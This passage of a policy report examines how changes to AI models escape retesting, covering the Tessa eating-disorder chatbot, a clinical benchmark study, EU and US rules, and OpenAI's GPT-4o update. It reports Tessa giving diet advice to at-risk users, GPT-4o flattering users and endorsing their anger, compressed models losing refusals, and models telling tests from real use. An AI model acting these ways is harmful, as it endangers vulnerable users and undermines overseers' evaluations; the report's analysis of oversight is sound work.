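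Maxwell posted about the conversation on social media and sent NEDA screenshots of it. Less than 24 hours later, on 30 May, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, had already repeated the test. WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* reports that she told Tessa she hated her body and wanted help, and the chatbot soon brought up losing weight in a healthy and sustainable way. Conason objects that encouraging people with eating disorders to lose weight fuels the illness.

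Tessa didn't behave this way with everyone. Reporters from Vice and Gizmodo also told it that they hated their bodies and got no useful reply or none at all. Cass called its addition an "enhanced question and answer feature", so the feature may have responded mainly to questions, but Conason's account fits that explanation poorly.

NEDA, Cass and the researchers disagreed about how the advice had got in:

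- NEDA first told Cheddar that somebody had "hacked" the chatbot and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". It later blamed Cass for changing Tessa without its knowledge or approval.
- Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that his company had added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022. He told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change.
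- Fitzsimmons-Craft said that her team had not written the advice. She suspected that an error, or a feature somebody had turned on, had given Tessa abilities like ChatGPT's.

Cass's admission makes the hacking story unlikely and fits what Fitzsimmons-Craft suspected. Only the contract could show whether NEDA had agreed to the change. NEDA's claim that it didn't know is plausible, because a few days before Maxwell's test it was still telling Vice that Tessa followed predetermined paths, although the generative feature had been in place for months. Fitzsimmons-Craft described Tessa to NPR in much the same way.

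NEDA had earlier warnings about Tessa. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, reported that Tessa had told her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps. Rauws says this text was part of the script, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer that did come from the generative feature. Thompson said she didn't know which case he meant. Both could be telling the truth, since NEDA could have reported a bad answer without knowing a generative model had produced it.

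### General models against two medical products

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published Vishwanath's *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a study from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. It compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence, which is free to verified US clinicians and carries advertising, and UpToDate Expert AI, which doctors get by subscription.

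TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes three stages of testing. The researchers first used 500 questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam. The second stage used 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which graders score answers to health questions against criteria set by physicians. The third used 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's private GPT system at work, and also included the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers in this stage without knowing which system had written them, and three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

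| System | MedQA | HealthBench (of 100) | Clinicians' questions (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The MedQA result doesn't clearly separate the general models from the medical products. Claude beat OpenEvidence by 0.6 percentage points, or three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The gap on HealthBench is much larger. On the clinicians' questions, the general models led by 0.28 to 0.45 points, and all twelve raters ranked them above both medical products. Those products did no better than Google's free summaries.

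### The objections and the replies

*Nature Medicine* also published the peer reviews. In the first version of the study, an OpenAI model was the only grader for an OpenAI benchmark, and another OpenAI model scored highest. One reviewer called this circular. Vishwanath and his co-authors replaced it with a vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which reduced the advantage to OpenAI but meant that the three general models were grading themselves and their competitors. The researchers acknowledge this problem and now treat the clinicians' ratings as their main evidence.

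The reviewers also warned that the general models might have been trained on MedQA and HealthBench, since both are public. The study included the 100 clinicians' questions, which had never been public, partly to address this concern. The general models also did better on these, so memorised answers can't explain the whole result.

The systems' different ages may also have biased the comparison. For the revision, the researchers replaced GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with newer models, which they ran in February 2026. The medical products' MedQA and HealthBench answers apparently still dated from September to November 2025. The researchers queried those products again only for the clinicians' questions, so all the systems were equally up to date only at that stage.

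The researchers accessed the general models through their APIs but used a browser for the medical products, which they said offer no public API. In the browser, hidden instructions and length limits may affect the answers. The researchers also did not match the answers for length and format, arguing that a long-winded or badly organised answer is a real fault that clinicians would notice. That is reasonable for comparing products, but it means the study can't show how much medical specialisation itself helps or hurts. The researchers acknowledge this, since they don't know how either medical product works.

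The choice of questions may matter more than any of this, because all 100 came from clinicians who had decided to ask a general-purpose model. Adam Rodman, a physician interviewed in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as drug doses, and a general model for difficult cases. If the clinicians at NYU Langone divide their questions in the same way, the sample underrepresents the questions for which they prefer a medical product. The study also didn't assess citations, one of the reasons another doctor gave Spichak for preferring OpenEvidence.

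The raters agreed more about the ranking than about individual answers. Their agreement on single scores was only 0.10 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper reports that 89 to 95 percent of scores were within one point of each other, but that is easy to achieve when most scores are 3 or 4. Averages over 300 ratings per system vary much less, so the order of the two groups is more trustworthy than any one score.

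Both companies rejected the study. UpToDate told Spichak that the sample was small, that the study could not be reproduced, and that it lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The researchers had released their scoring rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set of questions. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, a co-author, said the researchers stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed general models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and had paid the physicians who rated the answers.

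Even if the allegation is true, it would not explain why all twelve raters preferred the general models without knowing which system they were scoring. It would be a reason to look more closely at the questions, because the researchers chose them.

### Refusals, omissions and harm

UpToDate Expert AI refused 19 percent of the clinicians' questions, compared with 1 to 3 percent for OpenEvidence and the general models. These refusals may partly explain its low average score. If every refusal scored 1, its average on the questions it answered would be about 3.7, level with Gemini's. If the average excludes refusals, they do not explain the gap.

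The raters' written notes are some evidence that refusals mattered. Raters could explain a score of 1 or 2, and the paper sorts 101 of these notes, excluding refusals, by type of fault. One note could count under several types.

| System | Factual error | Incomplete | Safety-critical omission | Disorganised | All faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
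| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Google AI Overview | 7 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 33 |
| OpenEvidence | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 52 |

On the questions it answered, UpToDate Expert AI drew about as many complaints as GPT-5.2 or Claude, although it answered fewer questions. OpenEvidence drew far more complaints. The authors concluded from its low score for clarity that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". It made few factual errors, which supports that conclusion, but it also had the most safety-critical omissions, and leaving out a warning is more than a problem of style. The notes were optional and the authors devised the categories afterwards, so small differences between the systems mean little.

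The study found no significant difference between the six systems in harmful content or hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that they are equally safe. The reported test statistics, 4.00 for harm and 5.00 for hallucination, are what would result if only two of the 600 answers were harmful and only one was hallucinated, though somewhat larger counts can produce the same values. By the formula used earlier for refusal tests, detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1 to 3 percent takes about 760 questions per system, and the study used 100.

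Benchmarks designed to measure harm can also rank systems differently. One of the study's reviewers pointed to NOHARM, a test of the clinical safety of medical recommendations, on which a specialised medical model narrowly beat the best general one. The study now includes a warning, added in response, that tests of knowledge and communication may not fully capture clinical risk. None of these tests followed patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

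### Several meanings of "replace"

A general model can replace a specialised one in some respects but not others. Researchers test accuracy most often, and the results depend on which models they compare. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones, but Google's MedGemma 27B, a medical model, often came second. *GastroGPT* reports that a model customised for gastroenterology scored 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for the best of three general models. But that test used ten simulated cases, was run by the customised model's developers, and included GPT-4 and Bard among the general models, both now long out of date.

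A small specialised model can cost far less to run than a large general one, even when the two are equally accurate. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the smallest MedGemma and the most expensive model in its comparison. The larger models were often more accurate, so a hospital would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to save money.

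Whether an individual doctor saves money by switching to a general-purpose model depends on the tool it replaces. OpenEvidence is free, so replacing it saves nothing. UpToDate Expert AI costs about $699 a year. At GPT-5.2's list price, a 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs about 1.6 cents, so $699 would pay for some 44,000 questions. If the model also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each question, $699 would pay for about 8,000, or roughly 30 per working day.

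Calibration is how well a system's expressed confidence matches its chance of being right. Two systems that score the same on an accuracy test can differ greatly in calibration. Suppose each gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and each expresses doubt about 150. If one system's 150 doubtful answers include 80 of its errors, a doctor who checks them all is left with 20 errors. If the other expresses doubt at random, the same amount of checking catches about 15 errors and leaves about 85. UpToDate Expert AI's refusals could be a crude form of good calibration if it declined the questions it would have got wrong, but the study doesn't show whether it did.

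Robustness means staying reliable when a question is oddly worded or outside the usual range. Specialisation can make a model more or less robust. The HIV study suggests that training on narrow medical texts may make a model less adaptable, but in the gastroenterology test the specialised model's scores varied much less than those of the general models. The *Nature Medicine* study provides little evidence on robustness because the researchers set the general models to vary their answers as little as possible.

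### A bounded set of answers

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI both generate their answers with language models, as one reviewer pointed out. The *Nature Medicine* study therefore compared general models with specialised products that also use language models. It provides no evidence on whether a general model can replace a scripted tool.

The capability Tessa lost was its restriction to a fixed set of answers. The original script couldn't produce a calorie target unless one of its writers had included it. Nobody measured whether Tessa performed worse after Cass's change, but a single generated answer is enough to show that the restriction was gone.

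An accuracy test would have missed the loss and might well have recorded an improvement. A script for a course on body image can hardly answer medical exam questions, so almost any general model would score higher. The advice could also have been marked correct, since the Wall Street Journal reports that doctors generally consider losing 1 to 2 pounds a week safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. The advice was wrong for Maxwell because of her history, which a general question about safe weight loss would not include.

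More testing can reduce this uncertainty but can't restore the guarantee. A clinician who spends 30 seconds on each line of a 1,000-line script can check that none of them recommends a diet in a little over eight hours. If a tester has 1,000 conversations with a generative chatbot and sees no diet advice, the chatbot could still give it in as many as about 0.3 percent of conversations. At that rate, if the chatbot served as many people as the helpline did, with one conversation each, about 210 people a year could get diet advice. The tester would also have to think of the right questions, and Maxwell's was an ordinary one.

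Chatbots restricted to a limited set of replies often give ones that don't fit, as when Tessa praised not eating. Some developers still accept this drawback. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes a rule-based chatbot that gives a 30-minute session to people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high satisfaction with another rule-based chatbot in everyday use, although only among users who answered a survey.

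Chan and colleagues hoped to use Tessa's transcripts to build an AI-driven version that could hold better conversations. A more cautious design would use a general-purpose model only to choose among replies that clinicians had written, as Tessa's classifier did. The model would probably be better than the classifier at recognising that "Don't eat" is not a healthy goal. It could still choose the wrong reply, but it could not send a calorie target that no clinician had written.

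## Testing and disclosure when a model is changed

Cass gave Tessa a generative feature in 2022, and NEDA was still describing Tessa as a scripted chatbot in May 2023. Developers of general-purpose models change their products far more often. The laws on when they must retest a changed model or disclose the change are mostly new. In the EU, California and New York, these laws concern the most powerful models and the largest harms, so they cover few of the losses described so far.

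### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and first makes it available in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain whom these duties cover. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation up to date for regulators and for firms that build on the model, though some open-source models are exempt from this duty.

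Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026.

The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a changed version does not count as a new model. It names quantisation, distillation and merging as techniques that make it hard to decide what counts as a separate model. A provider that compresses its model must therefore keep the documentation current and continue to assess the risks, but it doesn't have to follow the procedure for a new model.

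When another firm modifies the model, the Commission considers that firm the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough indicator is whether the firm used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, stresses that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

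A host that quantises someone else's model will stay far below the threshold. If the original training took a million chip-hours, the host would have to use more than 333,000 to pass it. Von Rad and colleagues quantised a model with 8 billion weights in 10 to 17 minutes, which would be under 30 chip-hours even on a hundred chips. A Commission spokesperson defended the threshold in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, saying that firms making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

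But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much quantisation changes a model's safety behaviour, since some versions that took minutes to make have lost most of their refusals. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so a regulator could argue that such a version differs significantly in systemic risk even if it took little computing. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

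### Updated reports and "similarly safe" models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details for models with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, but providers that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report that explains why the systemic risks are acceptable. The report must describe the versions on offer and any differences in their risks and safeguards. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must complete a full new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models,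 it must also send an update every six months, with some exceptions.

Signatories also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose. The trigger points can depend on time, training, the number of users or the computing used for each answer. A developer could choose "any change of precision" as a trigger point, but the Code doesn't require it to.

The Code's examples of changes that may call for an updated report include further training, access to more tools and an *increase* in inference computing, all of which tend to make a model more capable. The examples do not mention a reduction in inference computing, which is the usual result of cost-cutting. Leaving it out makes sense if the main worry is that a model will become capable enough to help with a biological weapon, because a weaker model is safer in that respect. It makes less sense for the losses in this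 report, in which a cheaper version keeps most of its knowledge and refuses less. The Code does cover such losses in principle, because an update is due when the model's "propensities" change materially, but the developer has to suspect the change before it has grounds to act.

Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. They don't have to send the six-monthly updates, publish a summary of the report or give outside evaluators free access after release. According to Kris Yotam's wiki page on the code, they can also skip independent evaluation before release, and whether a model counts as similarly safe depends partly on comparable benchmark scores.

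A cheaper version of an existing model is an obvious candidate for this treatment, but whether it should receive it depends on the benchmarks. Kadadekar's ten dangerous versions all roughly kept their quality scores. If the benchmarks measure only what a model knows, a compressed version that has stopped refusing harmful requests could look similarly safe. The signatory has to justify the claim of similar safety to the AI Office, which could ask for refusal tests, but the public may never see the justification.

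### California and New York

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A system card that contains this information is enough.

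SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification qualifies. A developer could say that only further training counts, which would exclude quantisation. It must comply with the definition it has published. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so outsiders can see a developer loosen its definition but can't stop it.

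The required assessments also cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes bad medical advice that harms 1,000 people in separate incidents.

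The law also does not prescribe any particular test. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits the annual outside audits in SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. Another California law, described in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires developers to document training data, but not safety tests, when they release or substantially modify any generative AI system.

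New York's law is nearly the same on this point. The original act did not require a transparency report. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment copied California's requirement, including the trigger for modified models. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that enforcement starts in January 2027.

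The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets large developers decide when a model is substantially modified. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to follow its own framework counts as a violation. A developer that didn't retest every compressed version would therefore risk a fine only if its framework had promised to, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

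Neither California's nor New York's law covers firms that host models or build products on them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that such firms are not frontier developers under New York's law, and California's definition likewise covers only those who train frontier models.

### Planned changes to medical devices

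Under US medical-device law, a maker generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Getting permission each time would be slow for software that changes every few months, so in December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device.

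The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, what results it will accept, and how the changes could affect patients. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can ship a change that follows it without asking again. If a change fails the agreed test or goes beyond the plan, the maker has to drop it or apply for new permission. The device must also keep its intended use, so a maker can't use a plan for reading chest X-rays faster to turn the product into one that recommends treatment.

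A language-model developer could write a similar plan for quantisation. It might state that it will serve an 8-bit version only if tests show that the refusal rate has not fallen by more than one percentage point. If the true rate is 99 percent in both versions, the number of prompts needed per version is about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² ≈ 1,200.

The value 1.645 gives a version that has lost a full point at most a 5 percent chance of approval, and 0.84 gives a version that has lost nothing an 80 percent chance.

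If the limit is agreed beforehand, a test can fail because it uses too few prompts. Suppose both versions refuse 99 of 100 prompts. A developer looking for evidence of harm finds none and ships the quantised version. Under the plan, the same result fails because, with so few prompts, the refusal rate could have fallen by as much as 2.3 points, which is more than the limit allows. A developer that saves money on testing therefore can't ship, whereas under the AI laws a small test makes the developer less likely to find grounds for a new report.

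The FDA's approach has limits outside medicine. A medical device has one intended use, so the FDA can identify which errors matter, but a general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses. An approved plan for such a model would have to be limited to a short list of capabilities, such as refusals and resistance to planted instructions, and would miss losses elsewhere.

### Four changes under these rules

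The table shows what each set of rules would require for the kinds of change described in earlier sections. The EU column assumes that the provider has signed the Code and that its model poses systemic risk. The last column assumes that the product is a medical device, which most chatbots are not.

| Change | EU | California and New York | US medical devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantised version from the developer | Update documents; new assessment unclear | Unclear | New permission or approved plan if safety could suffer |
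| Quantised version from an outside host | Probably nothing | Nothing | As above, for the device's maker |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Nothing, unless it weakens a safeguard the report relies on | Probably nothing | As above |
| Cheaper default model | Full assessment if new; unclear if already on sale | Report if new and above the threshold | As above |
| General model in place of a specialised one | Possible duties for the firm's product | Nothing for the firm | Probably new permission |

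A developer that quantises its model after release has to include the new version in its EU documentation. Whether it must also repeat the full risk assessment depends on whether it has reasonable grounds to think the risks have changed. Published evidence that compression can remove refusals might count as such grounds, but most of it comes from small models. In California and New York, whether the developer must repeat the assessment depends on its own definition of a substantial modification. If it serves a quantised version from the start, its first report covers the model, but neither state's law requires the assessments to use the precision that customers get.

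**Lower reasoning effort.** Anthropic's switch to medium effort in Claude Code changed a setting that users could change back, not the weights, so it is hard to call the result a modified version of the model. The EU's position is slightly less clear, because a recital in the Code says signatories should take into account the computing available when a model runs, which can affect how well safeguards work. If a developer's case for safety depends on reading the chain of thought, shorter reasoning could undermine that case and make an update necessary. The Code also lists a chain of thought that is harder for people to read as something the AI Office may need to know about.

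**A cheaper default model.** Releasing a new model can trigger duties that making it the default does not. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for free users, the model had been on sale for about a month, so the switch required no new report in California. Even the launch required none if Luna took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is possible for a small model, but OpenAI has not published the figure. In the EU, a material change in how people use a model can be grounds for an update, and making Luna the default for hundreds of millions of free users could qualify. But the EU's test is whether Luna's own risks are still acceptable, not whether those users have lost the protection of a better model. The withdrawal of ChatGPT's router raises the same problem, because a router is neither a new model nor a modified one.

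When a charity's supplier replaces a specialised chatbot with a general-purpose model, as in Tessa's case, the model is usually on the market already and its developer takes on no new duties. The supplier is not a frontier developer, but in the EU it may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, depending on what the product is for. The FDA's rules are the most likely to require new tests, because replacing a script with generated answers could clearly affect safety. But they would apply only if the maker intended the chatbot to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and many makers of wellness products avoid claiming that purpose.

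### Shorter tests

Even a developer that retests may not allow enough time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from months. People who had tested the models blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and was still testing thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

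Automated tests can do in hours what once took weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't prove that OpenAI tested less. But automation helps mainly with problems that someone has already thought to test for. Outside experts also need time to find weaknesses in a particular model, as the tailored attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the two versions were essentially the same. That is hard to establish without safety tests on the final version, because two versions can predict text almost equally well and still differ in how often they refuse.

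By July 2026, the complaints had spread beyond OpenAI. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside evaluators were getting days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. At a hypothetical limit of 20 requests a minute, a test of 2,300 single questions takes about two hours, while a test of 1,000 agent tasks with 100 steps each takes about three and a half days, or longer on a shared connection. Evaluators with only a few days can therefore test refusals but may not have time to test agents, which can do more damage.

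Good tests have also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to the fact that developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". More time alone would not solve every problem, since Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

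### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users excessively. It praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. This is OpenAI's best-documented failure to catch a bad update. The update was not meant to cut costs, but it shows that a routine change can get past a developer's checks.

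OpenAI explained afterwards that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI thought this signal had weakened the one that limited flattery. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence against the good scores, and OpenAI released the update.

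By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Running the same tests for longer would probably not have helped, since none of them measured flattery. OpenAI needed either a different test or a rule that let the testers' doubts stop the release.

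The frontier-model laws would not clearly have required either. California's law might have required OpenAI to publish a report if the company considered the update a substantial modification, but the assessments in that report would have covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### What developers have promised

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when quantitative results are good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, let some users try updates early, and announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic's promises included gradual releases and broader tests for every change to the system prompt. Both companies can change these policies at any time, and neither has to publish the results of each check.

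Signatories of the Code have made promises that address some of the evaluators' complaints. They agree to give enough outside evaluators free access to models after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate over findings, and normally not to delay their publication by more than 30 business days. But this access covers the most capable version of a model with regard to each risk, so a developer could comply fully without letting outside evaluators test the compressed version that most customers use.

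### The case against retesting every change

Requiring a full safety test for every change would be expensive and would often block harmless improvements. Anthropic made more than 3,000 changes to speed up Claude's website and desktop app in 2026. If each had needed to pass a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about 150 harmless changes would have failed by chance. Demanding stronger evidence before failing a change would reduce false alarms, but tests would then miss more real losses unless they used more prompts. The people who run these tests often also build safeguards, so routine testing takes time from more useful work.

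Most of those 3,000 changes could not have affected the model's answers, so a sensible rule would exclude them. For changes that can affect answers, a developer can begin with a quick check such as Kadadekar's, which would roughly halve the number of full tests if it works as well on other models. The Code similarly allows signatories to reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

Delay does the most harm when the change is a safety fix. Suppose a fault causes 100 harmful answers a day and a full test takes two weeks. Waiting for the test allows 1,400 more harmful answers. Suppose also that one fix in 50 introduces an equally bad fault that takes two weeks to find. Shipping the fix at once then leads to an expected 28 harmful answers. OpenAI's first correction to GPT-4o, an overnight change to the system prompt, would have been pointless if it had required two weeks of testing.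 The case for an exemption is even clearer when a developer restores the previous version, because the developer has already tested it and customers have used it.

A developer that delays a cost-cutting change to wait for test results, by contrast, loses only the savings. A rule could therefore require tests before a change that saves money, and allow a safety fix to be released first and tested afterwards. But developers would decide how to label their changes, and some changes fit both labels. When OpenAI began sending people in distress to GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, it presented the new model as an improvement in safety, but the model was also faster and did less reasoning.
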